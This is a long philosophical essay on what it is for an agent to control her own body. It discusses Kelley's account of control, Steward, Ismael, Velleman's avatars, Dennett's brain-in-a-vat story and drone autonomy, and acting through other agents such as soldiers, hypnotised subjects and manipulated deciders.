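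The modal condition is meant to rule out luck, and Kelley illustrates it with two basketball players. One makes her free throws in cold or warm air, tired or fresh, indoors or outdoors. The other can choose whether the ball goes in off the front rim, off the backboard or without touching either, but only when conditions are exactly right. Both have a good deal of control. *The contours of control* measures roughly the first player's kind, by counting successes over many circumstances. Its example is a darts player who, in a hundred cases, hits the bull's-eye 11 times, gets within an inch 46 times and gets within five inches 82 times. Those figures wouldn't measure the second player's kind of control, which is how closely her throw follows a change in her aim.

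This is also one of Kelley's objections to Frankfurt. Her other objection is that his account lacks an aim condition, which she thinks is because he never fully worked out what makes guidance the agent's own. She also doesn't require feedback. She counts a frog's tongue strike at a fly as an action, even though the frog can't redirect its tongue halfway.

The explanatory condition rules out cases in which a person gets what she wants without producing it. Suppose that a woman's stomach gurgles after lunch and she aims to digest her food. She does digest it, and would have done so in many slightly different circumstances, but her aim explains neither fact.

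In another of Kelley's cases, a doctor who can read minds sees that his patient intends to kick and immediately taps her knee, because he wants her to get her way. Her aim now helps explain the kick, but the doctor controls it and she doesn't. Most of the rest of the explanation is about him, and she isn't using him to kick. If she had known what he would do and intended to kick by means of his tap, both would have controlled the kick.

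#### A wink, a twitch and a lifted arm

A wink meets all three conditions. A woman winks at a friend because she aims to close one eye. She would still have closed it if the light had been slightly brighter or her eyelid slightly tired, and she would have closed the other eye if she had aimed to. Her aim explains the movement, and the remaining facts are about her nerves and muscles.

A twitch may move her eyelid in nearly the same way, but she isn't aiming at anything. If she happens to want her eye to twitch just then, because it would amuse the friend, she meets the aim condition. The twitch may also be quite robust, since a tired eyelid can keep twitching in any light. It still isn't an action, because it would have happened whether or not she wanted it to.

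Suppose a nurse lifts a sleeping patient's arm to wash it. The patient has no relevant aim, so the nurse controls the arm. Now suppose the patient is awake and would like the arm to go up, but the nurse lifts it without knowing this. The patient's aim doesn't explain why the arm rises, so the patient controls it no more than when asleep.

If a patient asks a nurse to lift her arm, she uses the nurse as a means. Kelley would say that both of them control the arm, in different ways and to different degrees, and that raising the arm can be the patient's own action if she has enough control over it.

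Many readers will resist that last verdict. Kelley defends it with the example of Venita, who strikes a football into a net with her leg. If we then learned that Venita had moved her leg with a handheld remote control, Kelley thinks we would have learned how she kicked and wouldn't deny that she had kicked. On Kelley's view, she would still have kicked even if someone else had to approve every button she pressed. Kelley attributes our reluctance to lack of practice, because almost every kick we have seen was the ordinary sort. Kelley claims only that the rising of the patient's own arm becomes one of the patient's actions, not that the nurse's lifting does.

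The case is less strange than it sounds if "control" comes in degrees, but it raises a problem for the question about the raised arm. Reflexive control is supposed to make bodily movement special, yet here someone has it over an arm that she moves through somebody else, the way she gets a window opened. The mover and the controller are the same individual, so on Kelley's definition, control over oneself need not be direct.

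#### Where the theory is most exposed

The nervous climber is a hard case for Kelley, because his intention explains why his hand opens and nearly everything else in the explanation lies inside him. She offers two replies. The first is that the explanation must involve the right sort of facts about his body and mind, and that everyone who works on explanation has to work out which facts those are. The second, which she prefers, is that the climber does control the drop slightly, because he intended it and would have lost his nerve in many similar situations. This control may fall below the threshold for action, and it isn't the kind that intentional action requires.

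Kelley's preferred reply is hard to reconcile with Di Nucci's diagnosis that the climber has lost control of his hand. The climber couldn't have tightened his grip if a ledge had appeared under his friend, and he couldn't choose when his fingers gave way. Kelley can accept both points as evidence that he had only a little control. But if a man whose hand shakes open against his will has even a little control over it, then "control" applies to more than steering.

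Kelley even counts a foreseen but unintended result as something the agent aims at. On this view, if a pilot bombs a factory expecting civilians nearby to die, killing them is one of his actions. Yet if the civilians had left the area, he might have been relieved, and he wouldn't have changed course to find them. He may well be to blame for their deaths, but he can be to blame without having aimed at them.

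Another objection to the modal condition is that a woman seems to act when she raises her arm because she aims to, even if a machine would have stopped her had anything at all been different. Kelley replies that we should also consider cases without the machine, and that the woman would have succeeded in many of them. If, even without the machine, the woman could have succeeded only in exactly the actual conditions, Kelley would doubt that her aim explained her arm's going up at all. Kelley's reply could also help Frankfurt with the man whom someone else was waiting to overrule.

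In a footnote, though, Kelley assumes that an individual consists only of its mind and body. This is the most important assumption for the question about the raised arm. She thinks that technology such as virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces will probably undermine it, but leaves the necessary changes for later work. If an individual does have other parts, she says, facts about those parts can also count as internal.

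Socrates could accept all three conditions and still deny that the woman controls herself. He would say that the controller is her soul and the mover is her body, so she controls something other than herself. Kelley thinks it is part of the concept of action that my actions are changes in me, so your laughing can't be my action however much I influence it. To keep his view, Socrates would only have to reject this claim or say that nobody ever performs the action of raising an arm. The three conditions specify what it takes to control a movement, but whether that movement is the controller's own depends on what the controller is. Kelley accepts this, agreeing with Lucy O'Brien that we can't separate the question of what an action is from the question of what an individual is.

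### Animals that settle what their bodies do

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward describes an agent as an animal that can move its own body, has some kind of point of view and at least simple mental states, and settles some of what its body does. For example, a dog at a gate can go through it or stay where it is. Nothing has settled which will happen until the dog settles it by going through. Steward calls this capacity to do something or refrain from doing it a two-way power.

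This answers the question about the arm more directly than any of the others. The woman is an animal, the arm is part of her, and when she raises it, she settles where it goes, rather than a desire or intention inside her. Steward also counts idle movements such as jiggling a foot as actions, without first looking for an aim behind them. Kelley leaves open whether drumming one's fingers is an action until we know whether a subconscious aim explains it and whether that aim is the agent's own.

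The drawback of Steward's view is that it makes agency incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, it was settled long before the dog was born whether it would go through the gate. Kelley points out that, on Steward's view, there would then be no actions at all. Kelley is willing to accept that two-way powers distinguish one important kind of action, but not that all action depends on them.

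Kelley's position is more plausible here. A physicist who proved determinism wouldn't have shown that dogs don't walk. It would be just as odd if seeing a dog cross a yard were enough to conclude that determinism is false. Steward knew about this worry and thought it could be answered, because she regarded determinism as a substantial claim about the world that nobody has established and that ordinary knowledge might count against.

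A weaker sense of "settle" doesn't depend on that dispute. Even if earlier events fixed what the dog would do, they did so through what the dog wanted and noticed. If it had wanted to stay, or had noticed a cat behind it, it would have stayed. In this sense, a dog settles where its legs go whether or not determinism is true, while a stone never settles where it rolls. Steward would say that the dog doesn't settle anything either, because it only carries out what was already fixed. But the weaker sense still distinguishes a dog that walks from one that someone drags.

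### Whether one part controls another

Aristotle's divided self-mover still casts doubt on these arguments. Suppose the woman is an animal and aims inside her make her arm go up. Then one part of her seems to be moving another, and it is unclear what she herself is doing. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, calls this the problem of disappearing agents. He complains that most attempts to solve it add deliberation or planning, when the problem already arises for a bear that reaches for food.

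McAdam's own solution depends on what an animal's parts are for. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver runs the ball into the end zone, the team scores, because the rules of the game and the players' positions make their actions count as the team's. He argues that an animal is organized in a similar way around the life that is good for its kind. Desire is the part whose function is to track that good and get the animal moving towards it, so when a desire moves the bear's paw, the bear moves its paw. Digestion also serves the bear's good, but it doesn't make the bear pursue anything.

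This explains how a part can act on behalf of the whole, but not why the whole includes the paw. The example doesn't help, because a quarterback is a separate agent who could play for another team.

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, distinguishes systems that govern themselves from collections of parts that only seem to. A termite colony builds elaborate structures and stores food, though no termite has a plan for the colony. Each termite responds in a fixed way to its immediate surroundings. When food runs short, the separate cells of a slime mould release a chemical, then crawl towards where it is most concentrated and join into a stalk and cap. Ismael calls this self-organization. The system is ordered, but nothing in it collects information about the whole and uses it to decide what the whole should do.

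Her example of self-governance is a ship, including its crew and instruments. Some sailors take readings and others plot the ship's position on a map. The officers compare it with the destination and send orders to the people at the sails and rudder. The ship moves, which changes the next readings, and the cycle repeats. No sailor or officer needs to understand the whole operation. For her, the ship governs itself because the information comes together in one representation of the ship and its surroundings, and this representation keeps affecting what the ship does.

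One advantage is flexibility. A termite's response to a given stimulus stays the same, or changes slowly with conditioning, but a ship heading for a port can respond differently to the same wind an hour later because its position has changed. Ismael suggests that a person is organized like the ship. Her body supplies information, a process in her combines it into a model of her body and its surroundings, and the model affects how she moves her limbs. Her heart and immune system work outside this loop. This may explain why the woman controls her arm but not her pupils, which the claim that she is an animal could not explain on its own.

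The loop also bears on the worry about parts. Ismael contrasts it with the case of a clockmaker who builds a clock and leaves it to run. We can easily describe the clockmaker and the clock separately, so whether we call the clock self-governed is only a matter of convenience. She argues that if the governing process and the rest of the system continually affect each other, we can't describe them separately. She compares them to two pendulums fixed to the same wall, which shake each other through it, so any description of how one swings has to mention the other. No occupant inside the person watches through her eyes and moves her limbs.

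This answers part of the worry. Aristotle's mover could remain unaffected by what it moved, which made it easy to mistake for a separate controller. In Ismael's system, a part can govern only by taking in information from the rest of the system. If one part acting on another were enough to show that the whole wasn't controlling itself, no ship with a crew could steer itself. A whole can control itself through its parts, so the signals the woman's brain sends to her arm are no evidence that she isn't moving herself.

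This doesn't show that the arm is part of what does the controlling. Ismael writes that what guides the human body is "a central governing subsystem located in the head", and someone who thinks that the woman is her brain could accept that description. He would agree that the brain and arm make up a self-governing system, and add that she is the part that governs.

Continuous mutual influence does not make two things one individual. Two pendulums that influence each other through a shared wall are still two pendulums. A pilot who flies a drone by live video constantly affects the drone, and the video constantly affects her. If this mutual influence made the drone part of her, she would be controlling herself when she flew it, and also when she danced with a partner who responded to her every step.

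## Thought experiments with tools, avatars and remote bodies

A pilot and her drone affect each other continuously, as do a woman and her arm. To find how controlling a drone differs from controlling an arm, philosophers have invented intermediate cases, such as a machine that contributes more to an action than a racket would, or a brain that controls a body several hundred miles away.

### Squashing cans and printing documents

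A man can squash a tin can by stamping on it or by pulling the lever of a crushing machine. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby says that he acts non-mediately when he stamps and mediately when he pulls the lever. Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, describes Hornsby's two ways of making this distinction. The can's being squashed is inseparable from the man's squashing it when he stamps, but separable when he pulls the lever, and in the lever case the machine does part of the causing. Hornsby draws the same contrast between pushing a door all the way shut and pressing a button that closes it.

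Hornsby (2015), in *Causality and "the mental"*, explains the non-mediate case with a woman pushing a cart. The cart's being pushed just is her pushing it, not a second event that she causes. Nor does she need to cause her own pushing, since she is able to push the cart.

On one view, when a woman raises her arm, the arm's going up simply is her raising it. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, discusses two reasons Hornsby gave for considering this view. The first is that an observer can't tell the raising from the rising. The second is that if the raising came first and caused the rising, it would have to happen inside the woman, where nobody could see it. Steward isn't persuaded, because some philosophers accept that two things can look exactly alike and share a place, as a statue and its lump of clay do. She thinks that raising an arm is the agent's causing it to rise,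 and that this causing is not an earlier event that makes the arm move. On either view, raising an arm can be a basic action, unlike crushing a can with a lever.

But the boundary of the body doesn't separate mediate from non-mediate action. The woman pushes the cart non-mediately, even though the cart isn't part of her. Pushing it isn't a basic action either, because she does it by leaning and walking.

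Printing a document is harder to classify. Hornsby points out that a person is still printing it after she has pressed the button, while her body is at rest, so her printing can't be just the movement of her finger. Ma asks whether she prints mediately. If she does, her printing the document must be separable from the document's being printed. Her printing might be only the pressing of the button, with the machine doing the rest, but Hornsby has ruled that out. Or it might include the machine's work and something else. The only candidate is her pressing the button, and Ma objects that this doesn't happen while her body is at rest. Ma concludes that her printing the document coincides with its being printed, so she prints non-mediately although the printer does much of the work.

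Ma gives up the second option too quickly. A dinner party can include both the cooking and the eating, and it continues after the cook sits down. Similarly, a person's printing can include both her pressing the button and the machine's work, and it can continue while only the machine is moving. Printing would then be mediate, as one would expect.

Ma explains the case differently. People can squash cans without a machine, so the machine is one means among others, but nobody can print without some kind of printer, so the printer isn't a means at all. Ma adds that if English had a verb "smuashing" for squashing cans by machine, smuashing would be non-mediate, even though the man at the lever would be doing exactly what he did before. Because the distinction can change when a language gains a verb, it doesn't show where the man ends and his equipment begins.

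Ma also contrasts machines that work only while their user works with machines that run by themselves once started, and this contrast is more useful here. The first kind extends what the user can do in space, while the second leaves her free to do something else. Someone who picks cicadas off a tree with a rod can feel through its tip whether it is touching shell or wing, while a cook who has put bread in the oven can read the paper as it bakes. A racket is like the rod because the player steers it throughout the stroke. This makes it harder to distinguish from an arm than a printer is.

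### Velleman's avatars

In *Virtual Selves*, Velleman argues that a person can come to be related to a figure on a screen much as she is to her own body. His example is Second Life, a virtual world in which each user steers a humanlike figure, or avatar, with a keyboard and mouse. Users describe their avatars' actions in the first person, so a man paralysed in all four limbs may say that he ran all the way.

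Velleman argues that controlling an avatar differs from a child's make-believe because the player can't make things up at will. A child can turn a pirate ship into a spaceship by saying so, but a player who wants a ship must get his avatar to build or buy one, and he can't see round a corner until the avatar turns to look. Because he can't change the virtual world just by saying so, Velleman thinks, he has real attitudes towards it. A player who sends his avatar into unknown territory is curious himself, whereas a child can invent a greedy pirate without feeling greedy. Velleman concludes that the beliefs and desires that move the avatar are the player's own.

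A beginner intends to press certain keys and, by pressing them, to make the avatar walk. With practice he stops thinking about which keys to press, just as a good typist decides to type "run" without choosing which fingers to use. Velleman thinks that a skilled player no longer intends to make the avatar walk, but simply to walk, with the avatar. He compares this with tennis. A player who tries to make her racket hit the ball will probably miss. She does better to try to hit the ball with the racket and leave the details to her hand-eye coordination, which practice has adjusted to the head of the racket. A skilled avatar user has acquired similar coordination.

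An avatar stands in for a player's whole body, unlike a racket, which only extends an arm. People rarely say that they walked with their bodies, because that is obvious. Velleman thinks players leave out their avatars for the same reason when they say that they walked. He concludes that the player really has a fictional body. He also says that even people who never play have a "default avatar", which is their own body.

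Velleman takes it to be literally true that the paralysed man is the agent of the avatar's run, because the man wanted to get somewhere in the virtual world and his intentions directed what the avatar did. The avatar's legs and the run are fictional, so in Velleman's phrase, the man literally performs fictional actions. Velleman doesn't claim that the man and the avatar are the same. Similarly, when a passenger on a crowded train complains about an elbow in his ribs and a stranger says "Sorry, that's me", she means that the elbow is hers. The argument applies only to committed players who spend much of their week in the virtual world as a single avatar.

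Velleman describes skill well, but a person may still act by means of things that are no longer part of what she intends. An experienced driver intends to turn left and gives no thought to the steering wheel. She even says "I'm parked round the corner" when she is standing in a shop, but it would be strange to conclude that the car is her second body. Similarly, the player still moves his avatar with his fingers. The avatar stops if his hands go numb, but he can still get up and restart the computer if the avatar freezes.

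Marcel's objection to an endless series of bodies applies here too. The player can treat the avatar as a body only because he has another body, which he controls without a keyboard. Calling that body his default avatar makes the two sound more alike than they are, because he can't log out of his own body.

The phrase also sounds like a modern version of Socrates' view, though most of Velleman's argument runs the other way. Socrates argued from the knife to the hand, whereas Velleman argues that people who become skilled enough with the things they use stop treating them as separate things to operate. At the end of the chapter, he says that a single mind can animate two creatures, one wholly real and the other partly fictional. This is closer to Socrates' view, because such a mind is hard to identify with either body.

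### A brain in Houston

Velleman notes that his chapter can be read as a reworking of Dennett's *Where Am I?* (1978), with avatars in place of robots. In Dennett's story, which he tells about himself, the Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck about a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its radiation would harm his brain but no other part of him, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat, and replace every nerve connection they cut with a two-way radio link. They tell him to think of this as stretching the nerves.

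In Daniel Dennett's "Where Am I?", the narrator visits the vat that holds his brain. When he switches off the brain's transmitter, he collapses until a technician turns it back on. He names the brain Yorick and the rest of his body Hamlet. He has always believed that his thinking happens in his brain, yet he can't think "here I am, in the vat" with any conviction. He first considers whether he is wherever Hamlet is, but objects that if Tom and Dick swapped brains, the man with Dick's old body would claim to be Tom. He then considers whether he is wherever Yorick is, but objects that if he robbed a bank in California and Texas locked up the vat while Hamlet went free, he would consider himself a free man. He also considers whether he is wherever his point of view is, and later whether he is in two places at once, like someone with a foot in each of two states.

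In the bank robbery example, Dennett wonders whether he would be a Texan criminal controlling "an accomplice of sorts" by radio. Hamlet, Dennett's remote-controlled body, would be an odd accomplice, because it has no plans of its own and can't back out. Distance doesn't seem to make it a tool either. Moving his brain an inch inside his skull wouldn't turn his arm into a tool, and it is hard to see why moving it a few hundred miles should. Anyone who says Hamlet is a tool needs to find a difference other than the length of the connection.

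There is such a difference, because the surgeons have replaced the nerves between brain and body but not the blood vessels. Dennett mentions that he can now drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, and that when aspirin isn't enough for a sprained wrist, Houston has to give the codeine to the brain in the vat. The loop of sensing and steering that Ismael described is still intact, but it is much less clear that Yorick and Hamlet still make up one living animal. Olson, who thinks that each of us is an animal, would have to settle whether they do before calling this reflexive control. In ordinary people the loop and the animal go together, so watching an ordinary arm go up can't show which of them matters for reflexive control.

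Dennett also says that radio delays stop him from following a moving object with his eyes when his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, but the delays would be too short for that. A radio signal gets from Houston to Tulsa in less than three thousandths of a second, and an ordinary nerve signal takes several times as long to get from a hand to the brain. If his body were on the Moon, though, he would wait about two and a half seconds to feel the result of anything he did, and he would fail to catch most things. Such poor control alone wouldn't make the body someone else's.

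The radio links between Dennett's brain in Houston and his body under Tulsa fail one after another. He loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and then his sight. When the last link breaks, he seems to move from being buried alive in Oklahoma to being in Houston without a body. He can now easily think of himself as being where his brain is, which he couldn't do when he stood beside the vat. He jokes that he must have an immaterial soul, since he has travelled between the two cities at the speed of light without gaining any mass. A more ordinary explanation is that nothing travelled, and his impression of where he was changed because he could no longer sense or move anything in Oklahoma.

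About a year later he wakes with a new body, which he calls Fortinbras. Its face startles him, but he soon stops noticing that the body is new. If Fortinbras is now his body, a person can acquire a body by having the right connections to it, whatever its history. This conclusion fits the view that a person is a brain. Someone who thinks that a person is an animal could instead say that part of one animal now controls what remains of another.

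### A second controller

When Dennett visits the vat again and switches off Yorick's transmitter, nothing happens. The technicians explain that they had built Hubert, a computer copy of his brain, before sending him to Tulsa. Hubert has received the same signals as Yorick ever since, and its outputs have matched Yorick's. A master switch determines which one controls the body. Dennett flips it back and forth, even mid-sentence, and notices only the click.

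While the two stay in step, the one without a connection can't tell that it isn't moving anything. It decides to lift a hand and the hand goes up, but it controls nothing. It doesn't meet the definition of control in *Elbow Room*, because the hand would have gone up even if it had decided to keep the hand still. It also lacks control under Kelley's theory, because its aim doesn't explain the movement. So a perfect match between what someone intends and what a body does isn't enough for control.

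At the end, Dennett flips the switch in front of an audience, and a different speaker shouts with relief. In the two weeks since their thoughts diverged, this speaker had heard his voice say things he didn't mean and felt itches that someone else scratched in the wrong way. He compares the experience to "being carried around in a cage".

He has felt everything that happened to the hands without being able to move them, and he still calls them his own. The drone pilot is in the reverse position, because she controls a machine in which she feels nothing. If he is right about the hands, having a body doesn't require being able to move it. But the other speaker has just as good a claim to them, and if the body belongs to both, whichever of them moves it is also moving someone else's body. Dennett leaves the ownership to a coin toss.

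### The drone without a pilot

In his Amherst lecture, Dennett attacks the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the head where an inner witness watches a screen and pushes buttons to make the body move. He says a drone pilot's console really is such a place, except that it is outside the drone. He and the philosopher Keith Frankish imagine giving the drone its pilot's abilities a few at a time, to ask how a machine could come to operate without her.

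Bortolotti (2019), in *Growing Autonomy 2*, reports the stages of drone that Dennett and Frankish described at a symposium. The first drone, the Recogniser, has sensors and a hierarchy of detectors that pick out features of its surroundings. Several controllers combine the detectors' signals, and their outputs compete to drive the motors. Engineers send the drone out, review how it performs and tune it. The Recogniser can't learn to recognise anything new, but the Regulator can, because it has generators that produce new detectors and controllers, and a monitor for its responses. The Reporter is a more complex stage, and the Ruminator, which follows it, interprets signals that it has generated itself. Dennett and Frankish argue that by representing its own picture of the world, the Ruminator becomes conscious of that picture.

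Dennett thinks simple autonomy requires only sensitivity to what matters for action, not consciousness, so it can appear before the last stage. By that standard, the Recogniser already has some autonomy, because it resolves conflicts between possible movements without anyone on the ground choosing for it. The Regulator has more, since it can also change how it will respond in future. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, Dennett says that there are many degrees of autonomy, so he doesn't need to pick one step at which the drone becomes autonomous.

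That is a reasonable answer for the drone's abilities, but remote control also depends on somebody else. Suppose the pilot keeps her console and watches a Regulator fly a search pattern, ready to take over if it heads for a power line. Like Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill, she may have control without touching anything. The drone is steering, and she is controlling it too, much as a rider controls a horse that picks its own way down a stony path. If she throws the console away, the drone governs itself more fully, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett similarly calls a person's free will a vulnerable ability to control oneself, which the person keeps only by guarding it against would-be puppeteers.

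Moving the pilot's work on board matters less than it seems to. Suppose that engineers leave the Regulator's computer in a shed and connect it to the motors by radio. Anyone who accepts that the man with his brain in Houston still moves himself has little reason to say that the shed is remotely controlling the drone, since shed and drone could make up one system that steers itself. Remote control requires a separate agent at the other end of the link. A human pilot in the shed would be such an agent, because she has a life and aims apart from the drone and uses it.

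### A racket she can drop and a limb she can't yet use

Velleman's example of the skilled player suggests a test on which someone's body includes whatever she moves skilfully without attending to the means. He doesn't state the test in that form, but he needs something like it to move from a player's skill to her having a fictional body.

The racket is a problem for this test. During a rally, a good player moves it with more skill than she moves most of her toes, and she thinks only about the ball. Yet when she drops it, she hasn't lost a limb, and nothing is wrong with her. A defender of the test might say that the racket was part of her body while she held it, so her body shrank when she let go. But then the racket would become part of her opponent's body if he picked it up, and a borrowed pen would become part of each borrower's body in turn.

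Being able to put an object down doesn't by itself rule it out as part of the body. Some people take off a prosthetic leg every night and may well think of it as part of them during the day. The leg is a better candidate than the racket because its owner organises her standing and walking around it, and no one else could easily wear it. These considerations are all matters of degree, and none of them is about how skilfully the person uses the object. Experiments can test whether practice changes how the brain handles a tool, but we would still need to explain why that change should count as making the tool part of the body.

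Skill isn't necessary either. A baby a few weeks old can't reliably reach for a rattle, and it will be months before she controls her arms as well as a teenager controls an avatar, but they are still her arms. An adult can also lose control of a limb that is still hers. In an example that Steward discusses, someone who has had a spinal anaesthetic tries to raise her right leg with her eyes closed, and is surprised when she opens them to find that it hasn't moved. Steward thinks that the failed attempt is still an action, because the person has probably changed something in her nervous system, but it isn't control of the leg.

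A revised test could count a limb as part of someone if she would control it directly once she had learned how. Under this test, the baby's arms are part of her, but so is every racket she might learn to swing. Excluding the rackets requires adding that the limb grew as part of her, that she feels with it, or that her blood supplies it. None of these additions is about control. Being part of someone and being under her control are therefore separate conditions, and bodily control is reflexive only when a limb meets both.

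### How far to trust the stories

A coherent story can refute a claim that two things must go together. Hubert is a good counterexample to the claim that anyone whose intentions match a body's movements must be controlling it. Nobody has to build Hubert, because the claim is about what control is. A story is much weaker evidence about real brains. Dennett can stipulate that the surgeons replaced every connection without losing anything, and his mistake about radio delays shows how easily a technical-sounding detail can go unchecked.

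Impressions of where one is deserve even less trust. Dennett describes workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms and can feel how heavy and slippery the containers are. With some effort, they can switch between seeming to be inside the sealed chamber and seeming to be outside it, but he thinks it would be extravagant to say that they travel back and forth. He also suspects that he could have trained himself to feel that he was in the vat, and that the ease of doing so would not depend on where his brain was.

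People's judgements about a case sometimes conflict. Dennett imagines Hubert and Yorick each running a body of their own and asks which would be the true Dennett. Yorick came first, but Hubert would have a kind of squatter's right if it had been running the original man's body for years. Dennett sets one legal intuition against the other, and more detail about the wiring wouldn't decide between them.

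The wording of a story can also influence what readers conclude. When the surgeons talk about stretching nerves, the body under Tulsa seems to be Dennett's own, a long way from his brain. When Dennett talks about a Texan with an accomplice, the same body seems more like something he operates. The radio links are the same in both descriptions, so choosing between them takes an argument about what a person is. Someone who already thinks she is her brain, or an animal, will probably read the story as support for her view.

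## Acting through another agent in philosophy and law

A woman can raise her own arm, but she gets a window open by speaking to her colleague, who reaches for the latch with his. He is not part of her, whether she is a soul, an animal or a brain. Yet people often say they did things that others did for them. A homeowner says she sold her house, although an estate agent found the buyer and a lawyer signed the papers. Philosophers and judges have had to work out when such claims are literally true.

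### What a colleague has that an arm lacks

Like the slave in Aristotle's comparison, the colleague differs from an arm or a racket in that he has his own aims, controls his own movements, has to understand what he is asked to do, and can refuse.

Some machines seem to have one or two of these features. A guided missile corrects its own course, and a lamp can respond to a spoken command, but neither has a preference for doing something else.

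An obedient soldier still makes his own choices, though he may seem less independent than the colleague because the army has trained him to do what he is told. When an officer orders him to clear a building, he decides where to step, and he wants to survive. He can also refuse the order. At My Lai in 1968, several American soldiers refused Lieutenant William Calley's order to shoot villagers. Others in the same company obeyed, though they too could have refused.

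*Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg, 2024) discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's theory, which distinguishes a deliberator from an executor. The deliberator can be accountable for the executor's action having a certain wrongful purpose. For instance, a soldier might blow up a bridge without knowing that his officer's purpose is to starve a town. The officer supplies that purpose and would be accountable for the action having it. The theory divides accountability between them, but the soldier still controls his own hands.

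A trained dog is a separate agent, with its own aims and control over its own movements, though nobody can explain a plan to it. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, gives the example of a hungry dog with meat in front of it. Even if it is certain that the dog will eat the meat, the dog settles the details of how. A shepherd relies on this when he whistles for his collie to go left, because he couldn't place its paws himself. It is less clear that the collie understands the whistle as an instruction, since it may have learned what to do at each whistle without knowing that the shepherd wants the sheep in a pen. But it can still ignore the whistle and chase a hare, pursuing an aim that the shepherd doesn't share.

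In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe. Five of the six obeyed, but so did all six members of a comparison group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. The obedience therefore doesn't show that hypnosis had taken away anyone's ability to refuse. A hypnotised person also has to understand the suggestion, and still avoids furniture while carrying it out. Even so, the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal laws, lists conduct under hypnosis as not voluntary.

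### Engineered choices

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) describes a case, invented by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which nobody gives any instruction. Just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate about whether to murder Ms White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Without the button, he would have decided otherwise. Plum still acts on desires that he endorses and that fit his character. He responds to reasons and can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

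Pereboom then changes the story in stages. First, neuroscientists create Plum and program him to be selfish, but leave him alone afterwards. Next, a strict upbringing makes him selfish. Finally, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible when the scientists press the button, and that no change from one stage to the next is big enough to make him responsible. If so, nobody is responsible for anything in a deterministic world.

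Buckareff objects that the button case is already unlike the others, because in it Plum doesn't even perform the intentional action of deciding to kill White. He compares it to a case Christopher Peacocke published in 1979, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and then chooses to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but only because someone else decided to move it. Most philosophers who discuss this case agree that the man doesn't act. Buckareff argues that Plum's deciding has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind, but that intention leads to his decision by way of the intentions of the neuroscientists, who make sure he reaches the result they want.

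Other people's help needn't have this effect. Buckareff imagines that Plum has brain damage and a reliable implant that lets him make decisions again. The implant has no intentions, and it does a job that part of Plum's brain would otherwise have done. If neuroscientists had promised always to help Plum reach whatever goals he had, Buckareff would compare them to the implant and say that they shared responsibility with Plum. The scientists in Pereboom's story, however, guide the process towards a goal of their own.

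"Guide" may be too strong a word for what Pereboom's scientists do. They press a button that makes Plum more selfish and then let him think, whereas Peacocke's neurophysiologist has to produce every movement himself. If Plum remembers a reason to spare White, he weighs it himself, though not heavily enough. The scientists know how his deliberation will end, but they do none of it for him, and they may have less to correct than a parent in a long argument with a teenager. Buckareff's conclusion would be better supported if the scientists watched each step of Plum's reasoning and adjusted it whenever he wavered.

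Even if Buckareff is right about the decision, it doesn't follow that the neuroscientists control Plum's body. Plum steps over puddles on his way to White's house, and if White moves, he changes his aim. He controls his movements as well as any other murderer does. The neuroscientists have interfered with what he wants, and they have bypassed his understanding and his power to refuse. Nobody asked him to kill White, so he doesn't know there is anything to refuse, whereas an officer has to give an order that the soldier can consider and reject.

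### Whether my action can include your movements

If a woman peels an apple, her action might end with her decision, with the movement of her hands or with the peel coming off. Ford (2018), in *The Province of Human Agency*, names these three views. Volitionalists think that agency is a power to affect one's own will, so they count even the movement of her hands as a consequence of her agency. Corporealists think that it is a power to affect one's own body. Ford traces the popularity of corporealism to Davidson's *Agency*. Ford defends materialism, the view that agency is a power to affect the material one works on, in this case the apple.

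Corporealists complain that volitionalists draw an artificial line between the will and the body. According to *Three Fronts of Intentional Action* (Tschögl, 2024), Ford makes the same complaint about the line corporealists draw between the body and whatever a person changes by moving it. If a person's act of peeling something doesn't stop at her decision to peel it, Ford sees no reason for it to stop at the skin of her fingers.

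The material can also be a person. Steward quotes Ford as saying that the immediate object of agency is never oneself, but "an extra-corporeal object or a second bearer of the power". Kelley cites Ford as a defender of the extended action thesis, which holds that one individual's actions can consist partly of other individuals' movements. She compares it to the thesis that a person's mind can extend into the things around her, and thinks that neither fits our ordinary concepts. She holds that an action of mine must be a change in me. But she points out that someone who disagrees could keep her account of control and drop the requirement that the controller and the mover be the same. The colleague's reaching for the latch could then be the woman's action, provided she controlled it enough.

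Steward thinks Ford's view leaves out too much, such as doing a sum in one's head, which isn't acting on an object or on another person. Ford accepts that a man adrift in space who can only blink and lift an arm is not an agent, whereas Steward thinks he is a very limited one. She also doesn't think agency must by definition involve moving one's body. If she could move tables whenever the wind was in the east, as casually as she moves her arm, she would count that as agency too.

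Tschögl worries that Ford gives no principled way to say where an action ends. If a barber's action includes the customer's hair, it might also include the job that the customer gets because he looks smart. Volitionalists and corporealists do draw a line, though perhaps in the wrong place. Ford answers that every view has trouble with boundaries. Tschögl accepts this but thinks that Ford's view has more trouble, because the more an action can include, the more there is to separate it from.

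Another person's movement could be part of what I do without being an action of mine. A general's siege of a city lasts for months after he signs the order, and it seems to include his soldiers' digging of trenches, but the general does not dig them. Similarly, Kelley says that the guests at a pot-luck dinner partly control the host's hosting. One could add that their cooking is part of the hosting, although the host cooked none of their dishes. Kelley would resist this, because she thinks that hosting a dinner consists of changes in the host, which we describe by mentioning things outside him.

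In the office example, this means that the colleague's opening the window can be part of the woman's getting it opened. She still didn't open it with his arm, because he had to decide for himself to do what she asked. If she had used her own arm, only her nerves and muscles would have come between her aim and the movement.

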